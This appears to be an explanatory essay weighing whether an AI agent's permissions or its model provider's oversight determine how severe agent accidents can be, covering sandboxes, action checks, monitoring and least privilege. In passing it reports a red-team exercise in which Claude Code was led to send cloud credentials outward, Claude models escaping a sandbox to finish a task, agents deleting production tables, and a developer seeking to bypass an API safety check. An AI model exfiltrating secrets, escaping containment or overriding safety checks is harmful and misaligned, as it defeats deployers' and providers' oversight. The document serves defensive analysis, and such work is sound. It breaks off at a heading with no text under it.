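# Whether permissions or model hosting determine how severe an AI agent accident can be

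## Agents, permissions and hosting, and what the dispute is about

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a command shell, a web browser or a cloud service. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Claude developer Anthropic, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. A chatbot's mistake does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent's mistake may already be an action, such as deleting a file or sending a message to the wrong mailing list.

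People who build and study agents disagree about what determines how bad an agent's mistake can get. Some say it depends on the agent's permissions, while others say it depends on the provider, the company that serves the model over a network and can therefore inspect its inputs and outputs. The disagreement matters because anyone can download the parameters of some capable models and run them without a provider.

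### One tool call, from request to effect

Suppose a developer at a small firm asks an agent to remove old test accounts from the customer database, and the agent picks a search pattern that also matches real customers. The firm pays a provider for access to the model and runs the rest of the software itself.

The scaffold, also called the harness, is the software around the model. It sends the developer's request to the model, along with standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The deployer, the person or organisation that sets the agent to work and gives it permissions, could prevent the deletion at this point by leaving the database tool off the list. The developer could prevent it by asking to see a plan first.

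The package then goes to the provider's computers, where the model runs. The provider can screen the incoming text, refuse it or suspend the account. The model may decline, or respond with a question about which accounts count as old. If it goes ahead, it outputs only a short structured text that names a tool and gives the arguments, in this case a database command containing the faulty pattern. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers. The provider receives this text before the firm does and can withhold it. The provider can place an action check here, which is an automatic review that can block a proposed tool call before it runs.

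OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes five steps: the application sends a request with a list of tools, receives a tool call, executes the code, returns the output, and gets either a final answer or more calls. Because the application executes the code, software under the deployer's control can intervene before a call runs. This scaffold can compare the call with a list of forbidden commands, run its own action check, or hold the call until a person approves it. In some of its apps, Anthropic lets users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that for consequential steps, such as requesting credentials or deploying a service, the scaffold should be able to override the model and suspend its autonomy until a human decides.

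If nothing in the scaffold stops the call, the tool connects to the database and presents a credential, such as a key or token, that identifies who is making the request. The database checks what that identity is allowed to do. An identity with read-only rights cannot delete anything, regardless of what the model wrote or who hosts it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes this as enforcement below the model's instructions, since the authorization layer receives a request from an identity with limited rights even if the model has misunderstood the task or built a strange argument. If those rights include deletion, the database deletes the customer records, and the firm can recover them only if it kept a backup that the same credential could not reach.

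The scaffold returns the result to the model and the loop starts again. The provider now learns that several thousand rows were deleted, too late to stop this call but perhaps in time to stop the next. It has had only partial information throughout. According to Anthropic, the model receives the deployer's description of a tool and the results that come back, but never the code behind the tool. A provider that reads a delete command may be unable to tell whether it targets a scratch copy or the live database unless something in the conversation shows which it is.

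Anthropic can run some tools on its own servers, including web search, web fetching and code execution, and the deployer only has to switch them on. In these cases the provider controls both the model and the environment in which the tool runs. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool calls still go through code that the deployer wrote.

### Accidents, permissions and sandboxes

An accident is harm that an agent causes without its user or an attacker intending it. The faulty search pattern qualifies, and so does harm from a careless instruction if the user did not want the result. Theft through instructions that someone hid in a web page is not an accident, because the attacker intended it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and accidents of this kind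 belong under malfunctions. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls the agents in question "benign but fallible", though its account of their fallibility also includes manipulation by outsiders.

Severity is how much harm one accident does, not how often accidents happen. The worst case is the largest loss an agent could cause in a given deployment.

Permissions are what the agent's credentials, tools and network access let it read, change or delete. They can be wider than the settings page shows. Goel uses the term "ambient authority" for rights that an agent picks up from wherever it runs, such as keys stored in the environment or access to an internal network. An agent that a user installs on a laptop often has all of that user's privileges, as *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) points out about programs such as OpenClaw.

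The blast radius is everything that a wrong action with given permissions could damage. Jarmak says it ends where "a new authorization decision is required". *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, reports a more formal version, in which the permissions form a graph and the scope of an action is every resource the agent can reach through that graph. The usual advice for limiting the blast radius is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the rights its current task needs. But according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the task needs them, partly because no developer writes an access policy for a request that a user has just typed in plain language.

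A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lets the agent read files but write only within the project's workspace, and denies network access by default. A sandbox can fail because it is itself software and has to be configured correctly.

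### Weights, scaffold and provider

An agent has at least three parts that can vary separately, but arguments about hosting often treat it as one object that a company either controls or does not.

A model's weights are its trained parameters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls a model open-weight if anyone can download its weights from the internet. Training shapes how a model tends to behave, and a downloaded copy keeps those tendencies until someone changes them, deliberately or not. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), one accident risk of open-weight models is that further training on harmless data can wear down the safety behaviour the developer put in.

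The scaffold runs the tool calls and can come from a different developer than the model. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, divides the whole system into eight layers. The second layer includes the choice between local and hosted models, the fourth includes the scope of credentials, and the fifth includes approval gates and sandboxes. A deployer can change where the model is hosted without changing the agent's credentials, and vice versa.

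The provider is the party that serves the model, and it is the easiest of the three to overlook. Goel models an agent as a tuple (M, T, E, P), for model, tools, execution environment and privileges, which does not record who serves M. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes agent security in its *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) as a responsibility that developers, deployers and users share. That list has no obvious place for a company that serves a model someone else developed.

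Deployers can get a model in five main ways:

- The developer's own app. The company that trained the model serves it and writes the scaffold. It may run the sandbox too: code that Claude executes in the claude.ai app runs in a container on Anthropic's infrastructure.
- The developer's API, an interface through which other programs send requests. The developer serves the model, while the deployer chooses the scaffold and holds the credentials.
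- A cloud reseller. A cloud company offers other developers' models alongside its own services. The tool-call loop does not change, and in Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* the customer's code again runs the function.
- An outside host of open weights. A company that did not train the model downloads it and sells access. Venice's *Function calling* page, from one such host, describes the same division of labour.
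- Self-hosting. The deployer runs the weights on computers it controls, with no provider in between.

An open-weight model can still be supervised if an outside company hosts it, because only self-hosting removes the provider. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that nobody can centrally monitor or moderate open-weight models, but an outside host can still monitor its own customers. A local agent can also use a remote model. Claude Code, for example, runs on the user's machine with access to the user's files, but sends its requests to a model that runs elsewhere. The checks in place vary between these arrangements, and even between two companies that serve identical weights.

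### The two positions

On the permissions view, an agent's credentials, tools and sandbox determine the worst accident it can cause, regardless of who hosts the model. A provider's checks may make harmful actions rarer, but any action they miss can do as much damage as the permissions allow, so moving to self-hosting doesn't change the worst case.

On the provider view, a company that serves the model adds protection that does not depend on how well the deployer set the permissions. People who run an open-weight model themselves lose that protection, so the same mistake with the same permissions is more likely to cause a very large loss.

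The answer matters for open-weight models. If the permissions view is right, releasing the weights adds little to the severity of accidents. If the provider view is right, every deployer who switches to self-hosting loses some protection, and that loss should be counted in the release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what already exists without it.

### Three meanings of "severity"

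The two positions conflict less often than their supporters think, because "severity" can mean different things. For one mistaken action in a given deployment, it can mean the largest possible loss, the average loss, or the probability that the loss exceeds some very large amount.

An invented example shows how the largest loss, the average loss and the chance of a very large loss can change separately. Suppose a firm's agent takes 1,000 mistaken actions, of which 999 cost $1,000 each and one wipes the live database at a cost of $5 million. The largest loss is $5 million, the average is about $6,000, and the chance of the very large loss is 1 in 1,000. If a provider's check blocks the database deletion four times out of five but misses all the small mistakes, and the agent does not try another route after being blocked, the average drops to about $2,000 and the chance of the very large loss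 to 1 in 5,000. The largest possible loss is still $5 million. If the firm instead removes the agent's credential for the live database, and nothing else the agent can touch is worth more than $1,000, the largest loss falls to $1,000 and the other two measures also fall.

People who hold the permissions view and people who hold the provider view can accept every number in that example and still disagree. The first group can say that the provider changed nothing about the worst case, and the second that a fivefold cut in the chance of disaster is what most people mean by protection. The choice of measure depends partly on who is asking. A firm with one irreplaceable database has reason to care about the largest loss, while an insurer covering thousands of such firms will look at the average loss and at how often enormous claims arrive.

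Averages need some care even when they are the right measure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate how often an agent breaks its constraints from how bad the violations are, and compute a safety score as

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

where the last term is the average severity among the runs that contain a violation. They keep this score out of their overall reliability figure, because averaging it with other qualities would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Their severity scale has its own ceiling. It assigns 0.25, 0.5 or 1 to low, medium and high harm, so a costly error and a ruinous one can receive the same score.

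The permissions view also risks being true by definition. If the worst case means the largest loss that the permissions allow, no evidence could show that something else determines it. The claim is testable only if "permissions" means limits that a deployer can identify and set beforehand, and those limits may not match what the agent can actually reach. The provider view needs a similar qualification. A provider's check adds independent protection only if it catches mistakes that the deployer's own controls would miss, no matter how many actions it blocks.

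## The case that permissions set the worst outcome

An agent can cause only the losses that its permissions make possible, however likely those losses are. Anthropic similarly divides the risk of its own deployments into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The company says that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents get more access. It would once have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but twelve months later such access was routine.

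### Worst case and average loss

Let P stand for the agent's permissions, and let R(P) be the set of all sequences of actions the agent could carry out with them. Each sequence s causes some loss L(s), which is zero for most sequences. The worst case is

W = max L(s), taken over every s in R(P).

The average loss also needs probabilities. If p_h(s) is the probability that the agent carries out sequence s when host h serves the model, then

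average loss per task = Σ p_h(s) × L(s), summed over every s in R(P).

The host h appears in the formula for the average but not in the formula for W. Moving a model from a provider to the deployer's own machines may make some harmful sequences more likely, because no outside company now screens the tool calls. But if the credentials, tools and sandbox stay the same, the same sequences remain possible, and the worst one does as much harm as before.

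Research on credential security uses a similar pair of quantities. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) gives each service a weight and defines the impact of a compromise as the total weight of every service reachable from the compromised point. It then multiplies each impact by the probability of that compromise and sums the results to get an average. If losses are additive and one run can damage everything within reach, the total reachable weight equals W.

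*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves a related result for agents that delegate work to other agents. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and each agent has a damage budget. An agent's maximal blast radius is the set of resources within its scope whose scores fit within its remaining budget. If delegation can never widen the scope or raise the budget, a sub-agent's maximal blast radius always lies inside that of the agent above it. The definition has no term for the model or its host. The paper presents the result as protection against attackers, but the same limit applies to what an agent can do by mistake.

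A provider could lower W if it blocked the worst sequences with certainty, since a sequence that can never run does not belong in R(P). Checks that judge whether a call looks harmful cannot provide that certainty. As Anthropic puts it, "Any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate." In an internal exercise in February 2026, one of its researchers tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among ordinary setup steps, asked the agent to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped this, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of reach. This was an attack, not an accident, but a user's careless instruction could look just as legitimate to a check.

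Providers can also affect W by running the tools as well as the model. The container in which the claude.ai app runs code lasts for one session and cannot access the user's files. Someone who replaces that app with a self-hosted agent on a laptop gives the agent much more to damage. On the permissions view, the loss of the container explains the difference, since a self-hosted model in an equally isolated container would have the same small reach. Comparisons of "hosted" and "local" agents can easily confuse this loss with the change in where the model runs.

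Hosting may also influence W through deployers' decisions. If a provider's safeguards make failures rarer, deployers have a reason to grant more access, which would make the worst case more severe.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm's agent handles 10,000 tasks a year and makes one destructive call per 5,000 tasks, or two a year on average. All the figures in this example are invented. A destructive call costs $500,000 if it hits the production database, which holds live customer data, and $5,000 if it hits a test copy. With production access, the expected yearly loss is 2 × $500,000 = $1,000,000. If the firm gives the agent a credential for the test copy only, the agent makes just as many mistakes, but the expected yearly loss falls to 2 × $5,000 = $10,000 and the worst single loss falls from $500,000 to $5,000.

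Now suppose a provider's check blocks nine out of ten destructive calls.

| Deployment | Destructive calls that run, per year | Expected yearly loss | Worst single loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production access, no check | 2 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Production access, with check | 0.2 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Test copy only, no check | 2 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Test copy only, with check | 0.2 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

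With production access, the check saves the firm $900,000 a year but leaves the worst single loss unchanged. The check would have to stop 99% of destructive calls to reduce the expected loss as much as the test credential does. Even then, the firm should expect a $500,000 accident about once every fifty years.

The number of tasks is a further reason to plan for the worst case. If destructive calls occur independently, the firm without a check has about an 86% chance of at least one production accident in a year. The check cuts that to about 18%, but over ten years the chance with the check is also about 86%. A deployer that plans to use agents for a long time, or in many places at once, can't assume that an unlikely loss will never happen.

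The example's assumption that the agent can do its job without production access favors the permissions view. If half the tasks are repairs to the live database, the firm has to do those by hand or give the credential back to the agent.

### What each safeguard changes

Least privilege lowers W by removing sequences from R(P). *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows how far an ordinary setup can be from least privilege. A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub, a site that hosts code, using an older type of access token, and asks it to summarize the open issues in one repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but the token makes about 40 tools available, 16 of which can write, and they work in every repository the user can access. A newer type of token could restrict the assistant to reading that one repository. But the user's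 next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository.

Separate test and production credentials lower W in the same way, provided that the test environment does not contain a production key. Read-only tokens stop an agent from deleting or altering data, but it can still leak anything it can read. Jarmak recommends deciding read and write access separately, partly because one organisation found that agents with too little visibility made decisions based on incomplete information. For example, an agent investigating a failed software release could read the settings, logs and health checks freely, but it would need a separate token to roll the release back. That token would cover one service and one version and expire after the call.

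Short-lived tokens mainly change the probability of a loss. In the scheme that Parkinson and colleagues propose, an agent starts with little authority and leases more for a limited time. In their simulation, which uses illustrative numbers, an agent fixing a build holds write access for 6 minutes instead of 20. They note that such a bound "limits exposure rather than harm", since a leak can take seconds. Suppose the agent in the worked example holds the production credential for only one task in twenty and can reach only the test copy the rest of the time. If destructive calls are spread evenly over tasks, the expected yearly loss falls from $1,000,000 to about $60,000, but the worst single loss is still $500,000. The real saving would probably be smaller, because destructive calls are most likely in the tasks that need production access. Expiry lowers W only where damage builds up slowly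 enough for the token to run out first.

Approval prompts also reduce the chance of an accident without ruling it out, since a person can approve a harmful action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of the prompts they saw and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew.

With a deletion delay, the system marks data as deleted but keeps it for a set period, say a week. The agent can still issue the same command, but the loss that follows, L(s), is smaller. If restoring the production database within that week costs $20,000, the worst single loss in the example drops from $500,000 to $20,000. This works only if somebody notices the deletion in time and the agent lacks permission to erase the data permanently before the period ends. A deletion delay does not reduce the harm from leaks.

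Backups also reduce L(s), but only if the agent cannot reach them. The remaining loss is the cost of restoring the data plus whatever changed since the last copy. In the PocketOS deletion of spring 2026, one credential gave access to both the live database and its backups. Jarmak says that no credential available to the agent should be able to delete or rewrite recovery material, or shorten how long the system keeps it.

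Goel tested some of these measures on an agent built with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, running each of four scenarios ten times without a safeguard and ten times with one. The agent went beyond its task in 40% of runs when it had a shell it did not need, and in none after Goel removed the shell. It accessed secrets stored in its environment in every run, and in none after Goel removed them. Filtering malicious instructions out of files was less effective, reducing unsafe runs from 90% to 50%. In the remaining scenario, an automatic policy check on scripts cut unsafe runs from 100% to zero, so the comparison does not cleanly favour permissions over checks. Zero unsafe runs in ten is also weak evidence, since the true rate could still be as high as about a quarter. The small sample hardly matters for the secrets, however, because an agent cannot leak secrets that have been removed from its environment.

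A firm limit on damage can also reduce the need for supervision. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI can offer a "full-auto" mode because its sandbox limits the damage it can do. TechInformed reported that in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn organisations against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and advise them to start with low-risk tasks.

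### From misuse to accidents

The permissions view resembles an argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argued that whether a model's output is safe depends largely on context that the model may not have. A phishing email, for example, may say only that a deadline is close and ask the reader to open a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker does not need to show the model. To refuse all such emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

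Narayanan and Kapoor wrote primarily about misuse. They thought their argument applied to many other failures, including accidents, "though less strongly", but did not give a full analysis, so extending it to agent accidents is an inference. The point about missing context applies fairly well to accidents, since a provider may be unable to tell a scratch copy from the live database.

But accidents have no adversary. A phisher has reason to hide an email's purpose from the model, whereas a deployer can tell the agent which database is live. The agent can also check before it acts. Better models should therefore reduce accidents more than misuse. There is some evidence that they help. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings, and found that the most recent models broke the rules much less often than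 older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. In the formulas above, a better model changes the probabilities.

The 2024 essay, which is about where to put defences, also doesn't claim that credentials fix the largest possible loss. It even gives the provider view some support. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a notable potential advantage of closed models is the ability to monitor queries and identify malicious use afterwards. They suggested that anyone who hosts a model, closed or open, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), argued that some safety measures do belong in the model.

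EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026), a blog post, applies a similar argument to the choice between open and closed models. It argues that "capability is not authority" and that only the system around a model can confer authority. The post quotes an OpenAI finding that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure can drop more than 100-fold when it runs with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt. This suggests that the software around a model greatly affects how often an agent does harm, but that frequency bears on the average loss, not on W. Someone who downloads an open-weight model also does not get that harness, which belongs to the provider.

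### The gap between mandate and authority

If permissions set the worst case, a deployer should look for differences between what an agent is supposed to do and what it could do. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) proposes that security teams track each such gap until someone closes it or accepts the risk, as they already do for software flaws. CVE is the public catalogue of flaws in software products, and it has no entry for an agent with too much access.

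An agent's mandate, in their terms, is what its instructions, work tickets and company policy authorise it to do. Its effective authority is what it can actually cause, given its tools, credentials, network reach and the controls that limit them. A gap between the two counts as a vulnerability if it persists, affects tasks that people routinely give the agent, and lets the agent cause a consequential effect outside its mandate. It also counts if the effect is within the mandate but the agent can cause it without a required check, or if there would be too little evidence to trace it afterwards. A reliable block reduces effective authority, so a provider's check would count as a limit on permissions if it never missed.

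In their field example, three developers on one team had turned off approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down. Their development environments also contained credentials that could reach production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the developers' agents ran DROP TABLE, which deletes an entire table, on production systems. In both cases the developer had recently created the table as temporary working space and intended to rebuild it. The actions were authorised, and the organisation lost no production data.

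These events would be missing from an accident record or have a severity of zero. But nothing in the setup could distinguish a temporary table from a critical one before the command ran, so W was the loss of the most valuable data the agents could have deleted. Salomon and colleagues recommend read-only production access by default, extra rights only when a task needs them, and a separate authorisation before any command that changes the structure of a production database. The organisation should then retest every affected setup. A deployer can do all of this with either a hosted or a self-hosted model.

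The example illustrates the gap but cannot show how common it is. Outsiders cannot check the confidential records behind it, and the three authors work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents. They do not report who served the models, so the case cannot show whether a provider's check would have made a difference.

### Two assumptions

The argument holds only if the agent's permissions are as narrow as the deployer intends. In practice they are often much wider. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more rights than they needed. Agents may well use the extra permissions. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a test of 11 agents, covering 544 scenarios, in which 6 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than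 30% of the time.

Some permissions are hard to find because they are indirect. Jarmak points out that an agent that cannot delete a backup may still be able to take on an administrator's role, edit the access policy, or have a less restricted service delete it. Parkinson and colleagues say their scheme's guarantees hold "whatever the model does", but only if every route by which the agent can act passes through the component that issues credentials. They consider this their most demanding assumption. Jarmak advises deployers to attempt the forbidden action with the agent's ordinary credential, confirm that the system denies it, and repeat the test after any change to roles or tools. If permissions turn out to be wider than intended, the permissions view can still be correct, because the error is in the deployer's estimate of W.

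The argument also assumes that the agent cannot expand its permissions, and it is more damaging to the view if this assumption fails. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. If that can happen, R(P) has to include sequences in which the agent gains access and then does damage with it. The formula for W still holds, but a deployer can no longer work out the worst case from the granted permissions alone, because it also depends on how good the model is at getting around them. A provider that stops the agent while it is still trying to gain access may prevent a loss that the deployer thought was impossible.

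## The case that a provider's oversight adds protection

A provider's oversight may help when a deployer gets its agent's permissions wrong. A firm that thinks its agent can reach only a test copy of its database has no reason to add safeguards for the production database. If an old key in the agent's environment opens the production database, the firm's permission limits have failed before the agent makes any mistake. A provider that reviews the agent's tool calls may still stop the agent from deleting the database, because the review does not depend on what the firm thought the agent could reach.

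Such a check can make very large losses rarer for deployers who have misjudged W, the largest loss the permissions allow, but it does not lower W.

### A check on someone else's mistakes

The benefit depends on how often both layers fail on the same call:

severe accidents per year = a × q × m

Here a is the number of destructive calls that agents attempt, and q is the share of those calls that the deployers' own limits fail to stop. The provider's miss rate, m, is the share of the calls that get past those limits that the provider's check also lets through.

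Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 firms each intend to confine their agent to a test copy, and each agent attempts two destructive calls a year, so a is 2,000. The limits work at 950 firms. The other 50 have left a production key within the agent's reach, and every destructive call there hits the production database, so q is 5%. Without a provider's check, there are 100 production accidents a year, which cost $50 million at $500,000 each. A check that misses one call in ten cuts this to 10 accidents and $5 million, although the largest single loss is still $500,000. Removing the key would protect the 50 firms better, but they do not know it is there.

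The miss rate in the formula applies only to calls that got past the deployer, and it could be much higher than the check's average if the check relies on the same information the deployer did. A second layer therefore helps most when it uses different information than the first. Suppose a production database has a misleading name such as "test-2". The name may have led the firm to hand over the key, and it may also lead the check to approve the deletion. If the check misses seven in ten calls of this kind, it prevents 30 accidents a year instead of 90.

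### Before the call runs

A provider has seven main ways to intervene, and most of them come too late to stop the first harmful call.

| What the provider does | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Scans incoming content for hijacking instructions | Before the model proposes an action |
| Reviews a proposed tool call | Before the call runs, if the software waits for the result |
| Requires confirmation | Before the call runs, if a person has to answer |
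| Watches conversations and accounts for abnormal behaviour | Usually after the first harmful call |
| Suspends a conversation or an account | After detection, so it stops only later calls |
| Corrects a faulty model for all users | After the first accidents, before further ones |
| Investigates across customers | After accidents, to prevent repeats |

Content scanning looks for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers whose agents operate a desktop, describes classifiers that automatically scan screenshots and other tool results. When they flag something, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Developers have to contact support to turn this off. Google's *Computer Use* guide describes a similar scan that blocks execution, but developers have to turn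 it on. Both scans protect against attacks rather than accidents. If an agent reads an outdated setup note that says to reset the database, a scanner built to find hostile text may well let the note through, because nobody wrote it as an attack.

Reviewing the proposed action is more useful against accidents. Google's system can label each proposed click or keystroke as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. Its policy categories include payments, outgoing messages, changes to health or financial records, and "data modification", which covers changing files and deleting stored data. An agent could do any of these by mistake. Developers can switch some categories off, although the model may still ask for confirmation. Google's example of how to do this disables the data-modification policy for an agent that is cleaning up a local folder by archiving old logs, a task where removing the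 wrong files is an obvious risk.

Google's label also has no effect unless the developer's software acts on it, since that software performs the clicks. Google tells developers to ask the user whenever the label requires confirmation. But the placeholder function in its Python example prints the reason and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer, so if a developer copies it unchanged, every flagged action goes ahead.

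A provider has more control in its own apps, where it both writes the scaffold and serves the model. In Anthropic's browser extension, one classifier checks incoming content and another checks every action before it runs, according to the help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. The extension blocks a flagged action or pauses it for the user's approval. Anthropic presents these classifiers mainly as a defence against prompt injection, but when Claude works on its own, the screening also assesses each action for risk.

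OpenAI's confirmation rules explicitly cover accidental damage. They advise developers of computer-use agents to have the agent ask the user immediately before it deletes local or cloud data, changes account permissions or runs newly downloaded software. The user's original request can be enough for moving or renaming files, while the user should take over for the last step of changing a password. But OpenAI leaves enforcement to the deployer's application, so on their own the rules are advice to the party whose mistakes the provider is supposed to catch.

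OpenAI's API can also raise its own safety check, and OpenAI's sample program stops when one is pending unless the developer adds a human approval step. In a 2025 post on the company's forum, *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a developer described the API rejecting requests until the application acknowledged such a check, and asked how to make the agent ignore the error and continue. A check that a program can acknowledge without a person reading it gives little protection when the deployer wants the agent to continue regardless.

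### After the first harmful call

Some provider monitoring now checks for misunderstandings. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes how the company reviews an agent's reasoning and actions to see whether it is interpreting the user's instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The monitoring covers OpenAI's Astra models in ChatGPT, in its coding agent Codex and through the API, according to the company's help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*

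This review runs alongside the agent without holding actions back, so a harmful action may finish before the system flags it. Stopping the conversation does not undo the action. Late review can still make an accident less severe if the damage builds up over many calls. Suppose an agent meant to close dormant customer accounts starts closing 400 active ones, one call at a time. A monitor that stops it after the twentieth call saves the other 380. If the agent closes all 400 with one command, the monitor can flag the closures only after they have happened.

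How well a provider's monitoring covers an agent depends on details the deployer may never have considered. On OpenAI's Responses API, a developer interface, the system can stop a conversation only if the requests preserve its context in certain ways. Otherwise the deployer can receive an alert, but the agent carries on. Requests through another OpenAI interface, Chat Completions, get none of this monitoring, though other safety checks still apply. Two firms using the same OpenAI model can therefore have different protection. OpenAI also tells developers to stop sending out actions once a block arrives and not to retry automatically, because a block does not cancel calls that the deployer's software has already received.

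Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving data may leave two incomplete copies, and OpenAI offers no general way to resume an API conversation that its monitoring has stopped. In its own apps, OpenAI sometimes lets the user review the findings and continue.

Providers can also look for patterns across an account's history, but the current examples mostly concern misuse. OpenAI applies extra checks to some cybersecurity and biology requests, depending partly on the account's recent activity. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may block individual end users over suspicious biology or chemistry activity, and an organisation that repeatedly violates policy can lose access entirely. Accidents seldom follow such a history, since an agent may behave normally for months before it deletes the wrong database. Suspending the account afterwards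 can only prevent later deletions. Rate and spending limits can stop an agent that keeps repeating a costly action, but a single destructive command will usually stay under them.

### Correcting the model and investigating across customers

A provider can replace or withdraw a faulty model for every customer at once, while one firm's permissions cannot repair a fault in the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably withdraw existing copies of it.

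The fault in GPT-4o affected conversation, not tool use, but a provider could apply the same remedy to a model that deletes files too readily. The episode also partly counts against the provider view, because OpenAI's own update introduced the fault. A deployer running a fixed, downloaded version would have received neither the fault nor the correction.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later case, which involved an agent. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, staff observed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, the company built new tests, improved the model's training for long tasks, gave users more control, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. All this happened before any wider release, so a developer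 planning to publish weights could have done the same. After publishing them, that developer could still have issued a better version but could not have paused use of the old one.

The ability to correct a model after deployment is worth more if testing beforehand is unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment. Testing could also miss careless habits that appear only in real use.

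A provider that serves many customers also has evidence that no single deployer has. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the firm using it may blame its own instructions, but a provider that finds the same mistake at forty firms has reason to suspect the model. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to look for such failures in real conversations. The method relies on users' responses to detect and diagnose the model's mistakes. An unattended agent may get no response, so this kind of evidence is probably scarcer for agents than for chatbots.

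Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that investigating afterwards is easier than building safety into the model, partly because an investigator can assess hundreds of queries from an account together instead of judging each one alone. They had malicious accounts in mind, but reviewing queries together should also help explain accidents. They thought developers had disclosed too little to show how well monitoring worked in practice.

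### What a downloaded copy leaves behind

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A developer loses these powers over any downloaded copy. *Open Technical Problems* adds that a developer can publish input and output filters with the weights, but that users can trivially disable them.

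Both papers are mainly about people who misuse models. *Open Technical Problems* pays particular attention to tampering, such as retraining a model to remove its safeguards, and one of its main examples is modified image models used to create child sexual abuse material. Its case for central monitoring includes identifying customers and enforcing acceptable-use rules. Identity checks do little about accidents, such as when an honest firm's agent picks the wrong folder.

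Removable filters also pose a different problem for accidents than for crime. Unlike a criminal, a firm that runs an agent on its own database would benefit from keeping the filter, but it may never install it, or may turn it off after too many false alarms. A self-hosting deployer could avoid losing this protection by running a similar check itself. Central correction and investigation across customers are harder to replace, because they depend on one party seeing and serving many deployments.

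Toh and Jain come closer to accidents when they discuss autonomy. They propose a scale from 0, for systems that only answer prompts, to 4, for systems that can acquire resources, create sub-agents or change their own deployment. Systems at level 3, which act for long periods with delegated authority, or at level 4 move towards the most restricted tier of access, even if their other capabilities would put them in a less restricted one. They argue that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single "misuse or malfunction". Proponents of the permissions view would attribute much of this danger to the authority that deployers delegate, which deployers can limit without restricting access to the weights.

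### O'Keefe's reply

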